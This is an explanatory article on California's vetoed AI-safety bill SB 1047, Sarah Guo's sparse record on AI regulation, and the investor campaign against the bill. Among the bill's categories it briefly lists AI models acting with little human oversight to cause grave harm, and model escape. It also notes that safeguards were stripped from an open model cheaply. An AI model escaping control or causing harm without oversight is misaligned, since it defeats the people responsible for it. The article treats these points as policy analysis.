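# Sarah Guo, Conviction and the Venture-Capital Opposition to California's SB 1047

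## What SB 1047 would have required

Sarah Guo is the founder of Conviction, a venture-capital firm that invests in young AI companies. In 2024 many such investors opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, because they expected its costs to reach the startups they fund. In no known letter, article or interview does Guo discuss the bill by name, and she is not among the 228 signatories of one open letter that asked the governor to veto it.

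State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It would have required a company to plan, before training a frontier AI model, for the chance that the model would help someone cause a catastrophe. The company would have had to publish that plan and test the model against it, and could have been taken to court if it had been careless. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, most heavily in mid-August, and passed it at the end of that month. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

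### Which models the bill covered

Almost all the requirements in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) depended on whether a model was a "covered model". A newly trained model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, as reasonably estimated by the developer. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold could have changed only with inflation.

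The two conditions coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Below that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so coverage depends on the dollar figure. The blogger thezvi, who favored the bill, was very confident in *Guide to SB 1047* that prices would fall that far by January 2027. In that case, the agency could have narrowed the law by raising the operations threshold, but lowering it would not have widened the law.

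A developer can estimate the operations in advance, because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the corrections. Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them (much of the 2024 debate called such models "open source"). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

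6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little under two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1, whatever it cost. A successor with twice the parameters, trained on twice the tokens, would use four times the compute, about 1.5 × 10^26, and would cross the threshold. The bill targeted that next generation of models, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

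Few startups train models on this scale. Many more fine-tune existing models, training them further to adapt them to a task, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have become a "developer" with its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one twelve-thousandth of that threshold. Llama 3.1 fell below the threshold for covered models, so fine-tuning it could not have triggered this rule.

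Below the threshold, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer. Thezvi reads the bill as keeping a company that released a covered model responsible for harm from strangers' cheap fine-tunes of it, if the company's lack of care had materially enabled that harm. But the final text is awkwardly drafted. It lists fine-tuned copies among "covered model derivatives" when the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, that excludes cheap fine-tunes. Thezvi's reading fits the bill's evident purpose better, but a court might have had to settle the question.

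### Critical harm and reasonable care

The bill was not about bias, privacy or ordinary product defects. The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
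- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

For a harm to count under the bill, the model had to cause or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the limits of that exception in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The harm would still count if a model used an expert's skill to piece together obscure virology papers into a route to a bioweapon, even though each paper was public. Calvin also wrote that if a malicious user turned a safe model into a dangerous one, but could just as easily have built the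 dangerous model from scratch, the original developer had not materially enabled anything.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, and here it meant doing what a prudent developer in the same position would do to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts would have weighed the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The standard already existed in California law. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of an earlier version that the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

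### The duties, from training to release

Before training a model, the developer would have had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to describe the company's protections, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. It would also have to address what might happen after others modified the model. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. The developer would name senior staff to enforce the protocol. It would also review the protocol every year and publish a copy, redacting only trade secrets, legally confidential information and material that could endanger the public. The attorney general could request the full version. The developer would also need cybersecurity good enough to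 protect the model against sophisticated attackers.

**Testing.** Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond those three purposes.

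**Shutdown.** The bill required a developer to be able to promptly halt training and shut down every copy and derivative of the model under its control. The limit to copies under the developer's control mattered a great deal for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. In June, the Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they download would contain no "immutable kill switch". The duty to take care before release still applied in full to open-weight developers and extended to derivatives.

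From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release.

The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Safety incidents included theft or escape of the model's parameters, failure of important controls, unauthorized use to cause critical harm, and behavior that no user had requested, but an event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

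SB 1047 would have made it illegal for a developer to stop employees from going to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or to punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. Employees would also have been protected if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. The protections would have extended to contractors' staff working on covered models, and developers would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

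Companies that operate very large computing clusters would have had fewer duties. They would have had to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether they meant to train one, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cluster to widen access to computing, but only if a later budget paid for it.

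### Who could sue, and for what

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing rights alone, so someone injured by a developer's carelessness could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. Employees could have asked a court for an order against retaliation.

The bill allowed fines only for violations that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and only if they occurred in 2026 or later. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, that means $10 million and then $30 million. Violators could also owe damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages where California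 law allows them. Fines for cluster operators and auditors were much smaller, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

The attorney general could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and for this the bill did not require that harm had already occurred. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he called a high bar "but reachable when truly necessary".

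SB 1047 would have voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. A large company therefore could not have required startups building on its model to pay its penalties as a condition of access.

### From the February text to the August text

The bill Wiener introduced was harsher and vaguer. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no cost floor, and it covered models that merely matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, it could have covered much cheaper models. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but it risked a perjury charge if the certification was false.

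By June, the bill included the $100 million floor and the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Most of the other changes came on 15 August, and many followed a 23 July letter from Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. The last column of the table lists the company's requests.

| Provision | February text | Final August text | Anthropic's request in July |
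|---|---|---|---|
| Cost floor | None | More than $100 million, as well as 10^26 operations | Already in the bill |
| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | No threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury clause | Remove perjury |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | No Division; an existing agency, under a new nine-member board | Abolish the Division |
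| Fines before harm | For any violation | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Only for protocol failures, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or on imminent risk | No such condition in the bill | Same limits as for fines |

Anthropic based its case on experience with its own safety policy. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that if the people building the models could not yet say which precautions work, there was a substantial risk that a new state agency would prescribe the wrong ones. It proposed that developers write their own safety plans and share liability if a defect in a plan led to a catastrophe. Anthropic believed that developers have a duty to try to make their models refuse destructive requests, because they can train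 them to do so. It therefore rejected the comparison to a laptop maker, whom nobody blames when a terrorist uses the laptop to make plans.

Wiener adopted much of this but not all. In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the burden to be feasible for companies like itself and thought the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It still had concerns about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The state could now issue binding rules for the mandatory audits, and Anthropic warned that poor implementation could draw the audits away from the bill's core safety questions. It also objected to the injunction power, which it considered much narrower than the earlier enforcement scheme but still open to overreach.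 The scheme as a whole was narrower, since the attorney general could no longer seek fines for violations that endangered nobody. But the injunction power itself was broader, because the February text had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The bill also kept the customer checks for cloud providers, which Anthropic had wanted removed, and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which it had wanted extended to 15 days.

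## What Sarah Guo has said about the bill and AI regulation

Guo has no documented position on SB 1047. Calling her an opponent is a guess, but it has some basis, since she worried about early AI regulation before the bill existed and many investors like her fought it.

Guo did not sign the *Open Letter* asking for a veto, but that is weak evidence of her position either way. For example, she may not have been asked, may have disliked the wording, or may have preferred to make her case in private. Some investors did sign, including Jack Soslow of Andreessen Horowitz and Mike Maples of Floodgate. (The Sarah Cone on the list is a different person.) Guo also posts on X and hosts an AI podcast, No Priors, with the investor Elad Gil, so a passing remark about the bill may yet turn up. Without one, it would be wrong to call her either neutral or an opponent.

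### The 2023 interview

Guo's most direct known comments on regulating AI come from *VC Insights on Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It was published on 3 May 2023, nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Near the end, the host Nathan Labenz asked Guo and Gil what they hoped and feared for society as AI spread.

Guo hoped that AI would spread skills more evenly, and recalled a paper, which she could not name, that found AI tools help less skilled people more than experts. Joking that she might "get speared" for saying so, she worried that policymakers might not understand that "alignment and safety research is deeply tied to capability research". She thought the subject deserved a "broad democratic conversation", but she could imagine regulatory capture, or a halt to much of the progress, before people "really figure out" what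 AI can do. She expected bad actors to misuse AI and people to build defenses against them, as they had with earlier technologies.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Guo did not explain how this research is tied to capability, but a familiar example is training a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers developed that method partly to make models safer, and it also helped turn text predictors into useful products such as ChatGPT. If alignment and capability work overlap this much, stopping either would also stop some of the other.

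Guo's argument works better against a moratorium than against SB 1047. Six weeks before she spoke, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. SB 1047 did not require a pause. A developer could have kept training and evaluating a model even if tests had shown an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and much safety research consists of such training and evaluation. Her argument would have applied if the attorney general had persuaded a court to stop a training run, or if the paperwork required before training had caused long delays.

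Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Anthropic shaped SB 1047, since Wiener adopted much of what it asked for. But rules protect a company from newcomers only if newcomers find them expensive to follow, and the bill's testing and audit requirements would not have applied to a newcomer spending less than $100 million on a training run. The worry is more plausible in the case of a startup trying to catch up with the leading labs. It could have crossed that threshold while it still had little revenue, and would then have needed the same annual audit as Google.

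Of Guo's remarks, the one about defenses is furthest from the thinking behind the bill. Society has mostly dealt with spam and computer viruses after they appeared, and the damage was tolerable. The bill addressed harms on the scale of a mass-casualty biological attack, where a defense that arrives six months late may be of little use. But the safeguards a developer builds into its own model are also defensive technology, and nothing Guo said rules out a legal duty to build them. She was answering a broad question in a few sentences and did not discuss who should pay when defenses fail.

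Gil's answer was much more hostile to regulation. Gil called it the "biggest short-term risk to the area" and argued that established AI companies were asking for rules partly to keep out new entrants. Gil saw perhaps a one-in-five chance that people would blame AI for the result of the 2024 presidential election, as many had blamed social media companies for Donald Trump's win in 2016, and that a wave of regulation would follow. Gil allowed that some rules might make sense, perhaps in the style of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose technical standards are mostly voluntary. Despite this hostility to regulation, Gil was a self-described "huge doomer" about competition between humans and AI over the coming decades.

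These views can't be attributed to Guo just because she and Gil host a podcast together. Earlier in The Cognitive Revolution interview, while explaining how he picks investments, Gil said that they had no formal business relationship and that he was speaking only for himself. Guo answered before Gil, and the conversation ended without her agreeing or disagreeing with his answer.

### Her later record

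In December 2024, about two months after the veto, Guo joined a panel at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. The newspaper released the discussion, moderated by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, as a 93-minute podcast, *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). Several panelists had reason to know the bill well. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund the Senate Judiciary Committee lists as one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. The panel also included Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Tim Wu, a law professor who had advised the White House on competition policy.

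According to the published notes, the panel set out to "find some common ground", but the notes do not attribute a view to any of the ten speakers. Guo's place on the panel therefore shows only that the organizers thought her worth hearing on the future of AI, not whether she would have supported SB 1047.

Guo's general philosophy is better documented. On her website, she lists her beliefs, including that "Stagnation is indefensible." She thinks people who oppose economic and technical progress are confused about where prosperity comes from, and that entrepreneurship and competition are the only known ways to produce progress reliably. She also believes that markets sort talent more fairly than "any selection committee", and that many systems are built for control when they should expand what individuals can attempt.

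The list does not mention AI law, safety testing or liability, and it is compatible with more than one view of SB 1047. Somebody who believes everything on it will probably start out suspicious of a new licensing office or board of regulators. But Anthropic does not oppose technical progress either, and it concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters and opponents often disagreed on narrower questions that Guo does not address, such as whether developers can foresee catastrophic misuse and whether a state agency can write sensible audit rules.

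A profile in Fortune (2025) is slightly more relevant to her 2023 worry about acting too early. Guo had once considered an AI language-learning startup and decided that the technology was not ready. She later saw from Duolingo how much had changed, and concluded that many existing beliefs about AI markets "don't make sense anymore". She was giving advice about investing, but the same reasoning could support waiting to regulate, since a law written for current models may not suit later ones. It could also support a law that lets developers write and revise their own safety plans, as SB 1047 did.

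Her record on liability is even thinner. *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars* (2026), a profile in the newsletter The AI Corner, describes a lawsuit against Casa Systems, the broadband equipment company her father founded. A large competitor sued on grounds that proved baseless, and the case settled for nothing, but Casa's legal fees that year exceeded its entire revenue. The AI Corner reports that she drew a lesson about business from this, rather than an argument against exposing young companies to lawsuits: a company always feels as if it could die tomorrow, and its real advantages are speed, product and focus.

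The profile also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on what she said in 2023. That year she argued for keeping her fund small and said she could have raised half a billion dollars but had chosen not to. By 2026 she had three funds totaling close to a billion dollars. Her views on regulation may also have changed, in either direction.

### Conviction's stake in the bill

Guo studied at the University of Pennsylvania and worked briefly at Goldman Sachs. According to her speaker biography at AI Engineer, a developer conference, she joined the venture firm Greylock in 2013, became a general partner there in 2018 and founded Conviction in 2022. Conviction's first fund was $101 million and its second was $230 million, according to The AI Corner, which reports that the second closed when Mike Vernal, formerly of Sequoia, joined the firm. AI Engineer gives 2025 as the year he joined, so Conviction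 was probably still investing from its first fund while California debated SB 1047. That entire fund would barely have paid for the computing in one training run at the bill's cost threshold.

The bill's final text allows an estimate of what Conviction's companies stood to lose. That estimate reflects Guo's financial interests but is not evidence of her opinions, because investors sometimes support laws that cost them money and oppose laws that would not affect them.

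Most of the companies she has backed build products on top of AI models. Examples in Upfront Summit's *Conviction in an AI-Native World* include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Such a company would have taken on a developer's duties only if it trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on an enormous scale. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the fine-tuning threshold is about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four-fifths of what Meta used to train that model from scratch. No maker of legal software needs to do that. The bill would have affected Harvey indirectly, as a customer, if it had made the leading labs charge more or release new models later. The size of that effect is disputable. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous", partly because of the $100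 million floor.

Guo herself thought that few startups should train large models. In mid-2023, The AI Corner reports, she put the number of companies for which it made sense at fewer than ten. She reckoned that it took 20 to 30 expert researchers, at least 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and months of work. Even a startup that met this description might have stayed below the bill's threshold. Suppose it used 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

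10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

The startup would have had to run the whole cluster for more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip per hour, that would have cost about $139 million. A three-month run would have performed about a third as many operations and cost about $43 million. A much larger cluster would have reached the threshold sooner, but a fund of $101 million could not have paid for one.

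Of the companies named in her biographies, the most likely to train a covered model was Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models as open weights. In 2024 it was probably well short of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its flagship model that summer, Mistral Large 2, had 123 billion parameters, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 136 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, almost nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Mistral does not publish its token counts, but a figure that high is very unlikely. The bill could still have affected Mistral later, since a company that competes with the leading labs has to keep increasing its computing. It would then have had to consider what others might do with the weights before each open-weight release.

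Baseten, which Guo first backed in 2019 while at Greylock and continued to invest in through Conviction, had a different interest in open weights. It runs AI models for other companies, so it benefits when good models are free to download. The bill's duties for operators of computing clusters were unlikely to apply to Baseten, because they covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. The open-weight models already available in 2024 were too small to be affected. Baseten's larger risk was that Meta or another American developer would not release its next model openly, for fear of what others might do with it.

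Baseten would not necessarily have lost business overall. The AI Corner reports that in 2026 the leading labs' prices rose sharply while Chinese and European developers released open-weight models close to the frontier. Customers turned to running their own models, and Baseten's revenue grew twentyfold in 12 months. If SB 1047 had raised the labs' prices, some customers might also have switched to running their own models, as long as Baseten still had good open models to run.

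## The investors' campaign and its arguments, June to September 2024

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm also known as a16z, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups, led the investors' public campaign against SB 1047. Guo is not known to have taken part. The bill drew little attention until 21 May, when the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. On 6 June a16z released a podcast about the bill, Midha and Harris's *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, asked listeners to call their Assembly members and urge a no vote.

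Two weeks later, Y Combinator sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter signed by more than 140 founders. According to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), about half of the startups Y Combinator supports were working on AI. Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, described the letter as the voice of "Little Tech", a name both firms use for startups as a political interest distinct from the largest technology companies.

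On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complaining that neither had yet sent him a detailed proposal, though he had first asked Y Combinator for feedback in 2023. a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter, a16z (2024), which is the fullest statement of the investors' case. The industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee four days later. After the bill passed, the association's president, Bobby Franklin, asked Newsom for a veto in a second letter, NVCA (2024), dated 12 September. The *Open Letter* was collecting signatures at about the same time.

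Most of these letters predate the 15 August amendments, so some of their objections were sound when the investors made them but outdated by the time Newsom had to decide.

### Startups

The investors mainly argued that a bill written for giant companies would hurt small ones. Franklin argued that compliance costs are hardest on small teams that put all their effort into building a product. Ramaswamy added that startups would have to hire outside lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk to be safe, and that the state would learn very little from such lists.

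Wiener replied that the bill did not apply to startups, because it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy called that floor "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several that a16z had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model, while a company's total funding also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and other expenses. By the NVCA's count, more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each, and a few very large investments raise that average. This suggests that few startups could have reached the floor. Still, those that did train models on this scale had no exemption, and a16z had invested in some of them.

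Ramaswamy also predicted that the thresholds would soon catch many more startups, because the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. He compared the thresholds to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. This is a good argument against a threshold that counts only operations. But under a $100 million floor, a startup with a fixed budget can train stronger models as computing gets cheaper and stay exempt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives this as the reason legislators added the dollar floor.

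In the podcast transcript *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked whether data, salaries, human feedback and earlier training runs would count toward the $100 million. The bill's final text counts only computing, at average cloud prices, which settles most of the question. It leaves some room for argument about runs that a developer abandons and restarts.

On fine-tuning, Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. He misread the bill, because its duties fell on "developers", and a small modification did not make anyone a developer. But he was right that the July text had no dollar floor for fine-tuning; the $10 million floor came in August. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the earlier threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations, with no mention of cost.

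Suppose a company released the weights of a model with twice the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on twice as many tokens. At $2 an hour for a chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one dollar buys about 7.2 × 10^17 operations. Training this model would cost about $210 million, so the final rule would have covered it.

The first startup spends $2 million on fine-tuning it:

(2 × 10^6) × (7.2 × 10^17) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

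That is about 5 percent of the compute threshold and a fifth of the dollar threshold, but it is enough to train the model on roughly 300 billion more tokens. The startup does not have to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to the amended bill, states that such a company "has no obligations under the bill".

The second startup spends $12 million. At the same price, this buys about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, so the startup passes the dollar threshold but not the compute threshold and has no duties either. Computing would have to be about three and a half times cheaper for $12 million to cross both thresholds. If prices fell that far, the startup would become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties, and would take over responsibility for that model from the company that released the original.

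The maximum fine for a first violation is 10 percent of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". The bill does not settle whether that includes the original training or only the fine-tuning. The maximum would be $1.2 million if a court counted only the fine-tuning, and about $22 million if it included the original training, which is more than the $12 million the startup spent. The investors' argument is strongest for a company like this, which would have far less money than the leading labs for compliance. But few startups would spend $12 million on computing for one fine-tune.

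Y Combinator and the NVCA warned that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that moving would not help because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, a claim The Nation (2024) repeated. Ramaswamy made one of his better legal points in reply: the bill contained no such condition, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The final text still defines a developer without mentioning location, so a court would have had to decide how far the law reached. In the same letter, Ramaswamy argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. His two arguments are in tension, as alternative legal arguments often are, because the easier it was to escape the bill by moving to Texas, the less it would have burdened companies there.

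### Open-weight models

A startup with no duties under the bill could still be harmed if it depended on free models and large companies stopped releasing them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that opponents made this argument when supporters pointed to the cost floor. Meta told legislators that developers would be less willing to release models if they feared being held responsible for what other people did with them. Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare startup Tulip Trials, wrote under the *Open Letter* that the company could not do its work without open-source AI.

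Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers did take the lead in open-weight models, but after the bill was vetoed, so it cannot have been the cause.

Much of the public argument was about the shutdown rule. Nobody can recall released weights, so Y Combinator warned of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener replied that the rule had only ever applied to models in the developer's possession, and that a June amendment had made this "crystal clear".

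The June amendment left unclear whether developers had to be able to shut down copies they did not control. It limited the requirement for modified and unmodified copies to those the developer controlled, but the phrase "a covered model" had no such limit. Ramaswamy pointed this out on 2 August, and two weeks later legislators added the missing words. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely treats the open-source claim as a simple falsehood and notes that a16z had invested in the company of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who made the same claim in an op-ed. His judgment is fair to anyone who repeated the claim after 15 August, but too harsh on those who made it earlier. Thezvi thought the final rule favored open models because it excused their developers from shutting down copies that might be dangerous.

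Ramaswamy also objected that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit backdoors in encryption. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down by turning off the servers, and the bill did not require a switch inside the model.

The greater risk for open-weight developers came from the duty of care before release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, only the refusals are left, and others can remove them. Brookings cites a demonstration in which people stripped the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A careful developer would therefore have had to judge the model as if it had no safeguards. If the stripped version gave terrorists substantial help they could not get elsewhere, releasing the model would probably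 have breached the bill. Otherwise, the developer could have released it, even though strangers would certainly modify it.

On thezvi's reading, the developer would also have remained responsible for cheap modifications. This improved on the 16 May text, under which, Brookings notes, another company could have altered a model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The amendments left a smaller difficulty. Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to it, but someone with the weights can often remove whatever marks its output. The California Legislature limited this duty to what was "reasonably possible", which might have been very little for an open model.

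Ramaswamy noted that Meta and Apple had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations, so the threat that Meta would stop releasing models was not empty. An open-weight developer cannot easily withhold a model from California alone, since anybody can pass on the files, so it would have had to release the model everywhere or nowhere. However, a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model can already be sued for the injuries that follow. The bill would have added to that risk by giving the attorney general power to act and by creating a written record of what the company knew. The extra risk was small for models available in 2024, which Wiener himself said could not cause critical harm, but it would have grown as models became more capable.

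### Liability

Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He saw AI models as neutral tools, like databases, and thought the law should punish the people who misuse them. He compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident caused by a driver who has modified the car. Y Combinator made a similar case in its letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes its argument that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models". Ramaswamy added that federal law already makes it a crime to build a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack.

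Those laws deter some people, but a terrorist group willing to kill thousands is hard to deter and cannot compensate its victims. The developer may be the only party that can foresee the danger and has the means to reduce it. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because the bill held a developer responsible only if it had been careless and its model had caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the bill would only hold AI companies to "the same standards that pretty much all other products are in America".

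In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the lobby group Chamber of Progress gave the more concrete example of a criminal who writes his own malicious code and uses AI only to draft the email that delivers it. Under the final text, this would almost certainly not have counted against the developer. The bill excluded harms from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to that software's ability to do damage, and people can write a convincing email without AI.

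Wiener's main reply was that developers were already liable. In May, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) had pointed to the Civil Code's duty of ordinary care, which applies to models of any size. Wiener said SB 1047 would clarify this vague duty, and in July he called the liability the bill created "profoundly smaller" than existing liability. Ramaswamy objected that existing liability is limited. Courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship between a software company and its customer.

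That rule matters little for mass casualties, since it does not protect a company from claims for death or injury, and the victims of a biological attack would rarely be its customers. It matters more for a cyberattack that mostly costs businesses money. Ramaswamy was also right about a broader point. Much of the liability under SB 1047 was new, even though the standard of care was not. Negligence law generally provides compensation after an injury, whereas the bill would have required a published plan, tests and audits before anyone was hurt, and let the state sue developers that neglected them.

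The complaint that the bill was vague weakened somewhat in August, when legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Ramaswamy had attacked the first phrase, which had little legal history, while courts have applied the second for centuries. But courts have not applied it to frontier AI, and Ramaswamy was right that there were no standard tests an auditor could use. In his comment under the *Open Letter*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that if companies had to guess what a court would find reasonable, the safest course would be to copy everyone else, and new approaches to safety would become legally dangerous.

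The final text partly supports Chilson, because courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. A better protocol would have counted in the developer's favor, but companies would still have been wary of an unfamiliar method they could not easily defend in court.

Some opponents thought that no amendment could fix the bill, because they disagreed with its supporters about where the law should intervene. In a letter of 27 August, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (R Street Institute, 2024), a coalition credited those supporters with amending the bill in good faith but objected that it still regulated the development of models.

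### Prison and other disputed claims

Y Combinator's most notorious claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The July text required an annual certification under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means willfully stating something known to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have qualified. Ramaswamy argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to uncertain estimates and might face prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. Brookings calls perjury convictions rare but mentions a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Legislators deleted the clause in August. The NVCA, which had warned of "potential imprisonment" on 6 August, did not mention prison in its September letter.

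Midha had also said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. Lovely points out that the bill at the time required reasonable assurance, which it defined as less than certainty. The NVCA made a related mistake in August when it criticized a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Legislators had already replaced that wording, and a16z had quoted the newer version four days earlier.

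The bill's defenders also made mistakes. Wiener told the two firms in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, although his own letter of 20 May had described a power to stop a company whose behavior posed an imminent threat. Brookings wrote that under the final text the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. That condition applied to fines but not to injunctions.

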